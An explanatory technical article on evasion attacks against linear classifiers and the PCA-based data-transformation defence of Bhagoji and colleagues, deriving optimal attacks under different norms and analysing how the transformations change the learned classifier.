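# Defending linear classifiers against optimal evasion attacks by transforming their features

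## Linear classifiers, evasion attacks and principal components

A linear classifier sorts inputs into categories by adding up weighted features. A spam filter of this type stores one number for each word in its vocabulary, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail, and flags a message when the total exceeds a threshold. Because the rule is a plain sum, anyone who knows the numbers can work out which few words to add or remove to bring a spam message under the threshold. Such an edit is an *evasion attack*, a change to an input at test time that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. A survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004, about a decade before researchers found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images.

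A defender can change the classifier or the data that reach it. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed changing the data by dropping or rescaling some of their *principal components*, which are directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. The defender does this before training and applies the same transformation to every later input.

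### Scores, weights and training

The input to a linear classifier is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The classifier multiplies each by the matching entry of a *weight vector* w, sums the products and adds a constant b, the *bias*:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

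With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector and bias, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In a classifier for handwritten digits, for example, the score for 9 must exceed the score for 7 before an image classified as "7" can be classified as "9". The difference between the two scores, (w₉ − w₇)·x + (b₉ − b₇), is itself a linear score with weight vector w₉ − w₇, so results for two classes apply to each pair of classes.

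MNIST is one of two public datasets that recur in this research. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, or a list of 784 numbers (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits (Yadav and Bottou, 2019, *Cold Case*). The makers of the dataset shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box and centred it in the frame, so the outermost pixels are nearly always blank.

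The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012) contains 10,299 records from 30 volunteers who walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down with a phone at the waist. Each record has 561 features computed from 2.56 seconds of motion readings. The training set covers 70% of the volunteers and the test set covers the other 30%, so test accuracy measures performance on people absent from training.

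A standard way to choose w and b from labelled examples is the linear *support vector machine* (SVM). Label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. The product y(w·x + b) is then positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and the SVM charges each training example the *hinge loss*

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

An example with a product of 3 costs nothing. One with a product of 0.4 is on the correct side but costs 0.6, because it lies too close to the boundary for comfort, and one with a product of −2 costs 3. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the squared weights:

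(λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bhagoji and colleagues print the loss as max(−1, y(w·x + b)), which lacks a minus sign. The corrected version, max(−1, −y(w·x + b)), is the hinge loss minus 1, and subtracting a constant does not change the best w. They trained their SVMs with scikit-learn's *LinearSVC*, which handles several classes by training one classifier for each class against all the rest. By default, it squares the hinge loss, so large errors count for more, and it penalises the bias along with the weights.

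The penalty on squared weights is a form of *regularisation*, which is usually used to stop the classifier from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. It can also make evasion harder, because a change of a given size moves the score less when the weights are smaller. A defender can therefore gain some robustness just by raising λ, so transforming the data is worthwhile only if it does better than that.

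### Evasion attacks and how to measure them

An evasion attack alters a classifier's input so that it gets the wrong label, without changing the training data or the classifier. Attacks that corrupt the training data are called poisoning. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. With two classes there is no difference. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*, and NIST requires it to be similar to the original under some measure of distance. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 9.

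The *budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. An *optimal attack* makes the smallest change that succeeds, and for linear classifiers an exact formula gives that change. Both terms depend on how one measures the size of a change. Four measures, called norms, are common. The table shows the size of two changes under each norm, for an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 0.5 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.05 |
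|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance between the two inputs | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any single feature | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | the total of all changes, ignoring their signs | 0.5 | 39.2 |
| ℓ0 | the number of features changed | 1 | 784 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can make the faint change to every pixel but not the strong change to one, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 allows only the strong change. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm. The norm should reflect what the attacker can do. ℓ0 suits a spammer who swaps a handful of words, though it isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same. ℓ∞ suits faint noise spread over a whole picture. Budgets also have a sensible upper limit. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any MNIST image into a uniform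 grey square, and they kept their ℓ∞ attacks below 0.25.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An *informed attacker* knows the classifier and any transformation in front of it, and computes the attack against both together, which is the "white-box" setting. An *uninformed attacker* knows the original classifier but not that the defender has added a transformation. Bhagoji and colleagues call this case "classifier mismatch". Their uninformed attacker has the training data and the original training settings, trains a copy of the undefended classifier, and uses the best attack against that copy on the real system. In NIST's terms this is a "gray-box" attack, since a "black-box" attacker starts with almost no knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs.

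Results against the uninformed attacker nearly always look better, but they deserve less weight because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once somebody guesses it. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. For a linear transformation, the informed attack is also no harder to compute than the original one, so there is little reason to leave it out.

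Three percentages describe how a classifier fares. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untouched test inputs that it classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly after the worst change within the budget. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If the attack is optimal, the three fit together:

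robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

LeCun and colleagues, for instance, list an error rate of 12.0% for a linear classifier on unprocessed MNIST digits, which is a clean accuracy of 88%. An attack that succeeded on a quarter of the correctly classified digits would leave a robust accuracy of 66%. The attack success rate alone can make a defence look better than it is, because it excludes inputs that the defended classifier gets wrong before any attack. Readers therefore need to see clean accuracy as well, especially because NIST regards some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

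### Principal components, truncation, whitening and anti-whitening

Suppose someone measures the height and arm span of a thousand adults and plots one point per person. Tall people tend to have long arms, so the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, which corresponds roughly to overall size. The second is the direction across the cloud, and a person's position along it shows whether their arms are long or short for their height.

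The same construction works for any number of features. First subtract the average from each feature. The *covariance matrix* C then records, for every pair of features, how strongly they rise and fall together, with the variance of each single feature on the diagonal. Any such matrix splits into three factors:

C = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, d directions at right angles to one another. Λ is a diagonal matrix that lists the variance of the data along each component, from largest to smallest, σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ σ_d². Multiplying an input by Uᵀ expresses it in terms of the components, and because this is a rotation, it loses no information.

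After the rotation, the defender multiplies each component by a chosen factor. For example, the cloud of heights and arm spans might have a standard deviation of 10 along its length and 2 across its width.

- *PCA truncation* (PCA is short for principal component analysis) keeps the k components of highest variance and drops the rest. With k = 1 every point slides onto the long axis, and the spreads become 10 and 0.
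- *Whitening* divides each component by its standard deviation. The cloud becomes round, with a spread of 1 in both directions.
- *Anti-whitening* with strength c multiplies each component by its standard deviation raised to the power c. With c = 1 the spreads become 100 and 4, so the cloud was 5 times as long as it was wide and is now 25 times as long. With c = 2 the ratio is 125.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write the whitening step as Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and show that infinitely many other transformations whiten the same data, each differing from this one only by a further rotation. Bhagoji and colleagues use Λ^(c/2)Uᵀ for anti-whitening, where a positive c has the opposite effect to whitening. Setting c = −1 in their formula gives whitening, and c = 0 gives only the rotation. They describe anti-whitening as a softer alternative to truncation because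 low-variance components shrink relative to the others but remain available to the classifier.

Real data often have many principal components that barely vary. In the MNIST images, some of these come from the blank borders, and more come from neighbouring pixels that tend to share a shade. Bhagoji and colleagues found that 331 of the 784 components account for 99% of the variance, so truncation can discard more than half of the components and leave the images almost unchanged.

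However, high-variance directions are not necessarily useful for classification, because the covariance matrix contains no information about the labels. If the task were to pick out people with unusually long arms for their height, the narrow direction across the cloud would matter, and truncation to k = 1 would destroy the signal while keeping over 96% of the variance. How much truncation harms classification depends on the directions in which the classes differ.

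### The proposal, and why it looks futile

The method that Bhagoji and three colleagues, all then at Princeton University, propose has three steps. The first is to choose a linear transformation, a matrix B, from the training data. The second is to train the classifier on the transformed examples Bx instead of x. The third is to multiply every input by B before classifying it when the system is in use. The principal components only have to be computed once, and each input then requires one extra matrix multiplication.

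Most earlier defences suited one type of classifier or one known attack. This one, its inventors argued, could be placed in front of any classifier. They tested it with SVMs and neural networks, on MNIST and on the smartphone data. The defender can also adjust k or c to choose how much accuracy on clean data to give up. The defence is meant to move the nearest adversarial example further away, not to make it hard to find, so an attacker can still run the usual attack. They reported that an informed attacker needs about twice the resources to succeed, and conceded that this does not solve the problem of evasion. A five-page conference version with the same title, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2018), followed in March 2018, and its abstract no longer mentions anti-whitening.

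There is an obvious objection, and it bites hardest for linear classifiers. Suppose that training on the transformed data produces a weight vector u. The score of an input x is then

u·(Bx) + b = (Bᵀu)·x + b,

which is an ordinary linear score on the original features, with weight vector w = Bᵀu. An SVM trained on the raw data could have chosen exactly that w. The transformation adds no new classifiers to the menu, and truncation removes a good many, namely all those that put any weight on the discarded components. If a more robust w was available from the start, it is odd that training should arrive at it only after someone has rescaled the data by hand. Bhagoji and colleagues raise the point themselves, granting that their approach "may seem futile" at first glance, and reply that standard training does not optimise for robustness.

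## The smallest change that evades a linear classifier

Anyone can check that reply, because there is an exact formula for the smallest change to an input that evades a linear classifier. They can apply it without searching for the change or guessing how skilled the attacker is. The formula works both before and after a defender transforms the data, so it can be used to compare the two classifiers on the same scale.

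### The shortest path to the boundary

Write s for the score w·x + b of an input x. If an attacker adds a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), the new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ.

The label flips once this total has the opposite sign to s. To reach the boundary, where the total is zero, the attacker needs w·δ = −s.

Many changes satisfy that equation, and under the ℓ2 norm the attacker wants the shortest. Any δ splits into a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w·δ and only adds length, so the shortest δ has none. That leaves δ = −tw for some number t. Substituting gives w·δ = −t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w, so t must equal s/‖w‖². The optimal change is therefore

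δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖², and its size is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this result as the building block of an attack on neural networks. It describes the smallest change as the one that projects the input orthogonally onto the boundary. The score there is exactly zero, so the attack multiplies the change by 1.02 to cross the boundary. Doubling the change turns the score from s into −s, which puts the input as far inside the wrong class as it was inside the right one.

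Multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies both the score and the length of w by 10, so every input stays the same distance from the boundary. Stronger regularisation therefore increases this distance only if it shrinks the length of w by a larger factor than it shrinks the scores.

A classifier can withstand large random noise and still be easy to evade, because the size of the change needed to flip a label depends on its direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares random noise with the optimal change. Under ℓ2, the noise has to be larger than the optimal change by a factor of roughly √d to flip the label with some fixed small probability. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, √d is 28. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so most of the noise doesn't affect the classifier's score.

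### Other norms

The argument about perpendicular parts works only for ℓ2. For other norms it is easier to start from the score and ask how far a change of size 1 can move it. The answer is the *dual norm* of w, defined as the largest value of w·v over all changes v of size 1. A change of size ε can then move the score by at most ε times the dual norm, so bringing the score to zero takes a change of at least

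|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) contains a short derivation along these lines. For the ℓp norms, which add up the p-th powers of the changes and take the p-th root, Hölder's inequality identifies the dual:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

By itself the inequality shows only that no smaller change can succeed. The attacker also needs a change that attains the bound, and for any p above 1 this one does:

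δᵢ = −s · sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (|w₁|^q + … + |w_d|^q)

Multiplying each δᵢ by wᵢ and summing gives −s, as required, and setting q = 2 recovers the projection above. The result is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997), Mangasarian trained classifiers using a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the explicit formula to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

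| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of the weights | Optimal change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: the length of w | each feature moves in proportion to its weight |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: the sum of the absolute weights | every feature moves by the same amount |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: the largest absolute weight | only the feature with the largest weight moves |

To lower the score under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker subtracts ε from every feature with a positive weight and adds ε to every feature with a negative one. To raise the score, the attacker does the reverse. Franceschi and colleagues picture the inputs within this budget as a cube around x. As the cube grows, it first touches the boundary at a corner, where every feature has moved by the full amount. Under ℓ1, the shape is a diamond with its corners on the axes, so it first touches the boundary where only one feature has moved.

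The ℓ∞ attack gets stronger as the number of features grows. If the weights have average magnitude m, a budget of ε moves the score by εmd over d features. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 0.05 for 10 features and by 3.92 for 784, even though each feature changes by no more than before. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this calculation to argue that a simple linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions, so the complicated behaviour of neural networks isn't needed to explain the vulnerability. This argument is incomplete because ordinary scores are also sums of d terms and could grow just as fast. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the condition that |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, in which case small changes suffice. This happens when the positive and negative terms of the score largely cancel.

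Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, call ℓ1 attacks "sparse" and ℓ2 attacks "dense". On an image, the sparse attack looks like scattered black and white specks and the dense attack like a slight blur. Their attacker shifts the score as far as a fixed budget allows, rather than finding the smallest change that evades the classifier. For a linear classifier, the best change has the same direction in both problems and differs only in length. Dividing |s| by the dual norm of the weights therefore shows whether an attack on a given input succeeds at any budget, and doing this for each test input gives the whole curve of robust accuracy.

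Hölder's inequality does not cover ℓ0, the number of changed features. If features can take any value, the attacker can always reach the boundary by changing one feature by −s/wᵢ, so the smallest ℓ0 change is 1 for every input. The measure is informative only when features have limits. The attacker then calculates how much pushing each feature to its limit would lower the score, and changes the features with the largest reductions first. For example, if a spam message scores 2.0 and the available edits would lower the score by 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the attacker needs three edits, because the first two lower it by only 1.8. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) notes that when every feature is either 0 or 1, ℓ1 and ℓ2 reduce to the same count, since each flip changes a feature by 1, while the ℓ∞ size of any successful change is 1.

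### Several classes

With more than two classes, the attacker can choose which boundary to cross. Suppose the classifier assigns x to class c. Its lead over a rival class k is itself a linear score, with weight vector w_c − w_k, so the distance to the boundary with k is

[(w_c − w_k)·x + (b_c − b_k)] / (dual norm of w_c − w_k).

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this for every rival class and choose the one with the nearest boundary. The inputs that the classifier assigns to c fill a region with flat faces, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. No other class can overtake c earlier on that path, because its boundary would then be nearer. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. This usually finds a small change but is not guaranteed to find the smallest.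 Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a related lower bound on the change needed for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly, and for linear classifiers this bound equals the smallest change.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Take an image that the classifier labels "7", with a lead of 1.0 over class 2 and 1.2 over class 9. If w₇ − w₂ has length 0.5 and w₇ − w₉ has length 0.8, the ℓ2 distances to classes 2 and 9 are 2.0 and 1.5. The attacker should therefore aim for class 9, even though class 2 has a higher score.

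Bhagoji and colleagues take their attack from DeepFool, but their printed formula omits the difference between the biases, so it is correct only when the biases are equal. Suppose that 0.3 of the lead over class 9 comes from the biases and 0.9 from the weights. The formula gives a distance of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, and after a change of that size the image still scores 0.3 higher as a 7 than as a 9. If the biases instead favoured class 9 by 0.3, the weights would contribute 1.5 to the lead, and the formula would give a distance of about 1.88, although 1.5 is enough. People often absorb the bias into w by giving every input an extra feature that always equals 1. This corrects the lead, but the dual norm must still exclude the extra weight, because the attacker cannot change that feature.

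Bhagoji and colleagues also describe the distance to class t as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier output t. For a targeted attack, this distance is only a lower bound. When the score of t equals that of the original class, a third class may already score higher than both, and the attacker then needs a larger change to make the classifier output t.

### Features with a limited range

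A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, but the optimal change often moves pixels past these limits. Consider two pixels with values (0.9, 0.2) and a classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −1. The score is 2.5 and the length of w is 5, so the ℓ2 formula gives a distance of 0.5 and moves the input to (0.6, −0.2). The second value is invalid. Clipping it to 0 gives (0.6, 0), which still scores 0.8, so the attack fails. The best valid attack sets the second pixel to 0 and lowers the first to 0.333. Its size is 0.60, a fifth more than the formula gives.

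Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the exact solution for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ when every feature must stay between 0 and 1. The features move as they would without limits, except that each stops when it reaches its limit and the others carry on until the score is zero:

- Under ℓ2, each feature that still has room moves in proportion to its weight.
- Under ℓ∞, each feature that still has room moves by the same amount.
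- Under ℓ1, the feature with the largest weight goes to its limit first, then the next largest, and the last one moves only as far as necessary.

The computation takes little longer than sorting the features. It also shows when evasion is impossible. With b = 0.5 in the two-pixel example, even a fully black input scores 0.5, so no legal change reaches the boundary.

Classifiers look safer than they are when an attack doesn't account properly for the range of allowed feature values. DeepFool projects onto the boundary first and clips to the range afterwards. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, replace this with the exact projection. The error is largest for ℓ1, where budgets are big compared with the range of a single pixel. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use an ℓ1 budget of 12 for colour images with pixel values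 from 0 to 1, which is more than any one pixel can change. For random inputs and a budget of ε, they calculate that the best direction changes roughly 2ε features or more, or about 24 here. Their corrected attack showed that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

The formula for an unrestricted attacker still gives a lower bound on the smallest change when the attacker is restricted, because restrictions can't make that change smaller. How loose the bound is depends on the application. When Demontis and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, they allowed the attacker to add keywords but not to remove them, since removal can break the file. Only keywords with negative weights help such an attacker, so a dual norm computed from all the weights overstates how easily the attacker can evade the detector.

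### Attacking through the transformation

The defended classifier, with weights u on the transformed data Bx, is still linear in x, and the vector Bᵀu holds its *effective weights*. Because the attacker edits x itself, every result above holds with Bᵀu in place of w, and the smallest change that evades the defended classifier is

|u·(Bx) + b| / (dual norm of Bᵀu).

Bhagoji and colleagues write their informed attack in this form for ℓ2. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives the corresponding distances for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with two or more classes, and includes the bias differences. If the defender subtracts each feature's mean before applying B, only the biases change.

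The transformation therefore hides nothing from an informed attacker and can only move the boundary. With PCA truncation, the vector Bᵀu is a combination of the components that the defender kept, so the optimal ℓ2 change is too. B maps any change along a discarded component to zero. The attacker can still use all the other directions, and the defence succeeds only to the extent that the retrained classifier has larger scores relative to the size of its effective weights.

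Using the dual norm of u here is an easy mistake, because it measures distance in the transformed space, where the attacker's budget does not apply. For PCA truncation under ℓ2, the mistake is harmless because u and Bᵀu have the same length. Whitening and anti-whitening stretch the axes, so the two lengths generally differ. Franceschi and colleagues observe that ℓ2 is the only one of these norms that a rotation leaves unchanged, so under the others even a pure rotation matters.

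*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Hölder's inequality to show that an attacker with budget ε can shift an input along a single principal component β by at most ε times the dual norm of β, and that this bound is attainable. If β has length 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can shift the input by up to 0.1 for any β. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the maximum shift is still 0.1 if β involves a single pixel, but it is 2.8 if β spreads evenly over all 784 pixels, because the absolute values of its entries then add up to 28. A truncation that protects well against ℓ2 attacks may therefore protect much less against ℓ∞ attacks.

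### A worked example

A classifier with two features has weights w = (2, 20) and no bias, and its input is x = (2, 0.2). The second feature takes small values but has a large weight, so both features contribute equally to the score: 2 × 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 8. For each norm used to measure changes to x, the smallest change that brings this score to zero has size 8 divided by the dual norm of w.

- For ℓ2, the length of w is √404, or about 20.1, so the attacker needs 8/20.1 = 0.398. The input moves to (1.960, −0.196), and almost all of the change goes into the second feature.
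- For ℓ∞, the absolute weights add up to 22, so the attacker needs 8/22 = 0.364. Both features fall by that amount, to (1.636, −0.164).
- For ℓ1, the largest weight is 20, so the attacker needs 8/20 = 0.4. Only the second feature moves, to −0.2.

The defender now drops the second feature and trains on the first alone. In the notation above, B is the single row (1, 0). Suppose training gives u = 1, so the effective weights are (1, 0). The score of x is then 2, and the informed attacker has to reduce the first feature from 2 to 0. That is a change of 2.0 under each of the three norms, about five times as much as before.

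An uninformed attacker still computes the attack from the old weights. The old ℓ2 attack, of size 0.398, lowers the new score only from 2 to 1.96. If the attacker continues in the same direction, each unit of distance moves the first feature by 2/20.1, or about 0.1. Reaching the boundary takes a total change of 20.1, which also moves the second feature from 0.2 to −19.8, though that feature has no effect on the classifier.

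| Smallest successful change | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.4 |
| Second feature dropped, informed attacker | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second feature dropped, uninformed attacker | 20.1 | 2.0 | never succeeds |

The defence makes the smallest ℓ2 change that evades the classifier five times as large, but measuring it with the uninformed attack gives a factor of 50. With a budget of 3, the uninformed attack would fail, although a change of 2.0 in the right direction succeeds. Under ℓ2, the exaggeration depends only on the angle between the old weights and the new effective weights, because the uninformed attacker needs the informed attacker's distance divided by the cosine of that angle. Here the angle is 84 degrees and the cosine is about 0.1. At 90 degrees or more, the uninformed attack never succeeds, however weak the new classifier is.

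The uninformed test gives erratic results under the other norms. Under ℓ∞, it happens to give the right answer because the old attack moves every feature equally, including the one the classifier still uses. Under ℓ1, the old attack moves only the feature that the defender removed, so the classifier looks invulnerable.

These errors can never make an attack smaller than the informed one, which is the smallest that works. Tests against uninformed attackers therefore overstate a defence's robustness, by an amount that is unknown unless someone also runs the informed attack. Bhagoji and colleagues ran both, but only the informed results measure how far the boundary has moved. Even a real fivefold gain on one input does not guarantee higher robust accuracy, which also depends on how many inputs the classifier gets wrong once the second feature is removed.

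## How a transformation changes the classifier that is learned

In the worked example, a classifier with access to both features could have reached the more robust weights by setting the second weight to zero. Whether training does this depends on the penalty on large weights, and a linear transformation of the data changes that penalty.

### The same training problem with a different penalty

Suppose a defender multiplies every training example by an invertible matrix B and trains an SVM on the results. Training then finds the u and b that minimise

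(λ/2)‖u‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(u·(Bxᵢ) + b)).

The loss on every example equals that of an ordinary SVM with the effective weights w = Bᵀu, so only the penalty needs rewriting. Because B is invertible, u = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w, which gives

‖u‖² = wᵀB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

Training on Bx with the penalty ‖u‖² is equivalent to training on x with the penalty wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. Every w is still possible, but the penalty is now larger for some and smaller for others. For instance, if B halves a feature, the weight on that feature has to double to have the same effect on the score, which quadruples its penalty.

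The derivation works for any loss that depends on the inputs only through their scores, including LinearSVC's squared hinge loss. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change of variables for logistic regression.

Bhagoji and colleagues derive this result for SVMs but print (BBᵀ)⁻¹ where the correct expression is (BᵀB)⁻¹. The two are equal when B is symmetric, but not in general. For the anti-whitening matrix Λ^(c/2)Uᵀ, the printed version equals Λ⁻ᶜ, which would apply the first principal component's penalty to the first pixel. They trained directly on the transformed data, so the error doesn't affect their experiments, and they state the correct penalty for anti-whitening later in the paper.

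Ordinary regularisation is the special case in which B is a multiple of the identity. Dividing every feature by 10 makes BᵀB equal to I/100, so the penalty becomes 100‖w‖², which is equivalent to multiplying λ by 100. A pure rotation has BᵀB = I, so it leaves the penalty unchanged. Rewriting the data as principal components therefore has no effect on an SVM unless the defender also rescales or drops some of the components.

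PCA truncation uses a non-invertible B, which rules out every w that puts weight on a discarded component. For the remaining w, the penalty is the usual one, because u and w have the same length. In effect, truncation puts an infinite penalty on the discarded directions. Wu and Xu (2020) describe regression on the leading principal components the same way in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*.

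An invertible transformation does not change the learned classifier's predictions when there is no penalty and the best weights are unique. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of least-squares regression with more examples than features, where a model trained to the end makes the same predictions with or without whitening. The transformation matters more as the penalty strength λ grows. If some classifier separates the training classes perfectly, the transformation matters however small λ is, because many weight vectors then have almost no loss and the penalty determines which one is learned.

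A transformation can also have too much influence. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of examples, a suitable choice of B can make training select essentially any classifier that is positively correlated with the true labels. If B stretches one direction far enough, training barely penalizes weight in that direction, and the learned classifier relies almost entirely on it. A defender therefore needs a systematic rule for choosing B. Bhagoji and colleagues base their rule on the variances of the principal components.

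### One scale from whitening to anti-whitening

With B = Λ^(c/2)Uᵀ, the product BᵀB is UΛᶜUᵀ, which is the covariance matrix raised to the power c. The penalty is therefore wᵀC⁻ᶜw. Write aᵢ for the weight on principal component i, which is the i-th entry of Uᵀw. The penalty is then a plain sum:

wᵀC⁻ᶜw = a₁²/σ₁^(2c) + … + a_d²/σ_d^(2c)

The table shows the price of one unit of squared weight on a component with variance 1 and on one with variance 0.01.

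| Transformation | c | Price at variance 1 | Price at variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-whitening | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Stronger anti-whitening | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| PCA truncation that drops the second component | – | 1 | infinite |

On raw data, an ordinary SVM penalises weight equally on high-variance and low-variance components, but it is not indifferent to variance, because a unit of weight affects the score less on a component that barely varies. A component's influence on the score is better measured by aᵢσᵢ, the standard deviation of its contribution. The penalty per unit of squared influence is 1/σᵢ^(2c+2). At variance 0.01 this is 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 for c = −1, 0, 1 and 2, while at variance 1 it is always 1. Holstege and colleagues derive the case c = 0 and conclude that ordinary regularisation already favours high-variance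 directions. Whitening removes that preference, and anti-whitening strengthens it.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights, shows how strong the preference is. It multiplies the part of the fit that comes from component i by

σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ),

as both *Ridge Regularization* (2020) and *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) explain. Truncation multiplies it by 1 or by 0. Anti-whitening replaces σᵢ² in the formula with σᵢ^(2c+2). To compare like with like, choose λ for each c so that a component with variance 0.1 keeps exactly half of its contribution. Ordinary ridge regression then keeps 91% at variance 1 and 9% at variance 0.01. With c = 1 the figures are 99% and 1%, and with c = 2 they are 99.9% and 0.1%. As c grows they approach 100% and 0%, so truncation is the limit of anti-whitening.

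Rescaling w and b together doesn't move the boundary, so only the ratio between the weights matters. In this calculation, ordinary ridge regression can shrink the second component relative to the first by at most a factor of 100, the ratio of their variances, however large λ is. Anti-whitening with c = 1 raises that limit to 10,000, and truncation removes it.

If all the variances are below 1, anti-whitening shrinks every component as well as exaggerating the differences between them, and the overall shrinkage acts like a larger λ. An experiment that varies c but keeps λ fixed can't separate these two effects, so a fair comparison requires choosing λ separately for each transformation.

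Even without a penalty, gradient descent favours high-variance components if training stops early. Wadia and colleagues show that in least-squares regression, after training for a time t from zero weights, the weight on component i has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−σᵢ²t) of its final value, where σᵢ² is the component's variance. At t = 3 that is 95% for variance 1 and 3% for variance 0.01. After whitening, the weights on both components converge at the same rate, so if the noise lies in the low-variance components, a model stopped early has fitted as much of the noise as of the signal. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to do little harm when examples far outnumber features, as in MNIST.

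Favoring high-variance directions improves accuracy only if those directions contain the useful information. In *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010), ridge regression and regression on leading components both shrank low-variance components nearly to zero on three datasets, although some of these components mattered. In the synthetic dataset, the twelfth component was known to be the most important. Wu and Xu find that, in many settings with more features than examples, the best penalty on a direction depends on how large the true weight in that direction is likely to be, not on the direction's variance. They judge penalties by prediction error on clean data, with no attacker.

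Whitening can also make a classifier more robust in a different sense. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on whichever combination of bird and background each classifier handled worst, because the classifier relied less on high-variance features such as the background. But nobody had altered those pictures to fool the classifier, and whitening lets a classifier put weight on low-variance components with little penalty, which an evasion attack can exploit.

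### Why low-variance components carry large weights

For components to have equal influence on the score, their weights must be proportional to 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation. A component with variance 0.01 therefore needs ten times the weight of one with variance 1. Bhagoji and colleagues base their defence on this observation. The optimal ℓ2 attack is a multiple of the weight vector w, so the attacker concentrates the change on the components with the largest weights. If those mostly have low variance, dropping them should hurt the attacker much more than it hurts the classifier.

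They checked the pattern by training a linear SVM on MNIST and plotting the size of its weight on each principal component against the component's standard deviation. Many components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. The exception was the first principal component, which has the highest variance and also received the largest weight. They attribute this to its close alignment with the difference between the class means. When they truncated the data and retrained, the link between low variance and high weight mostly disappeared.

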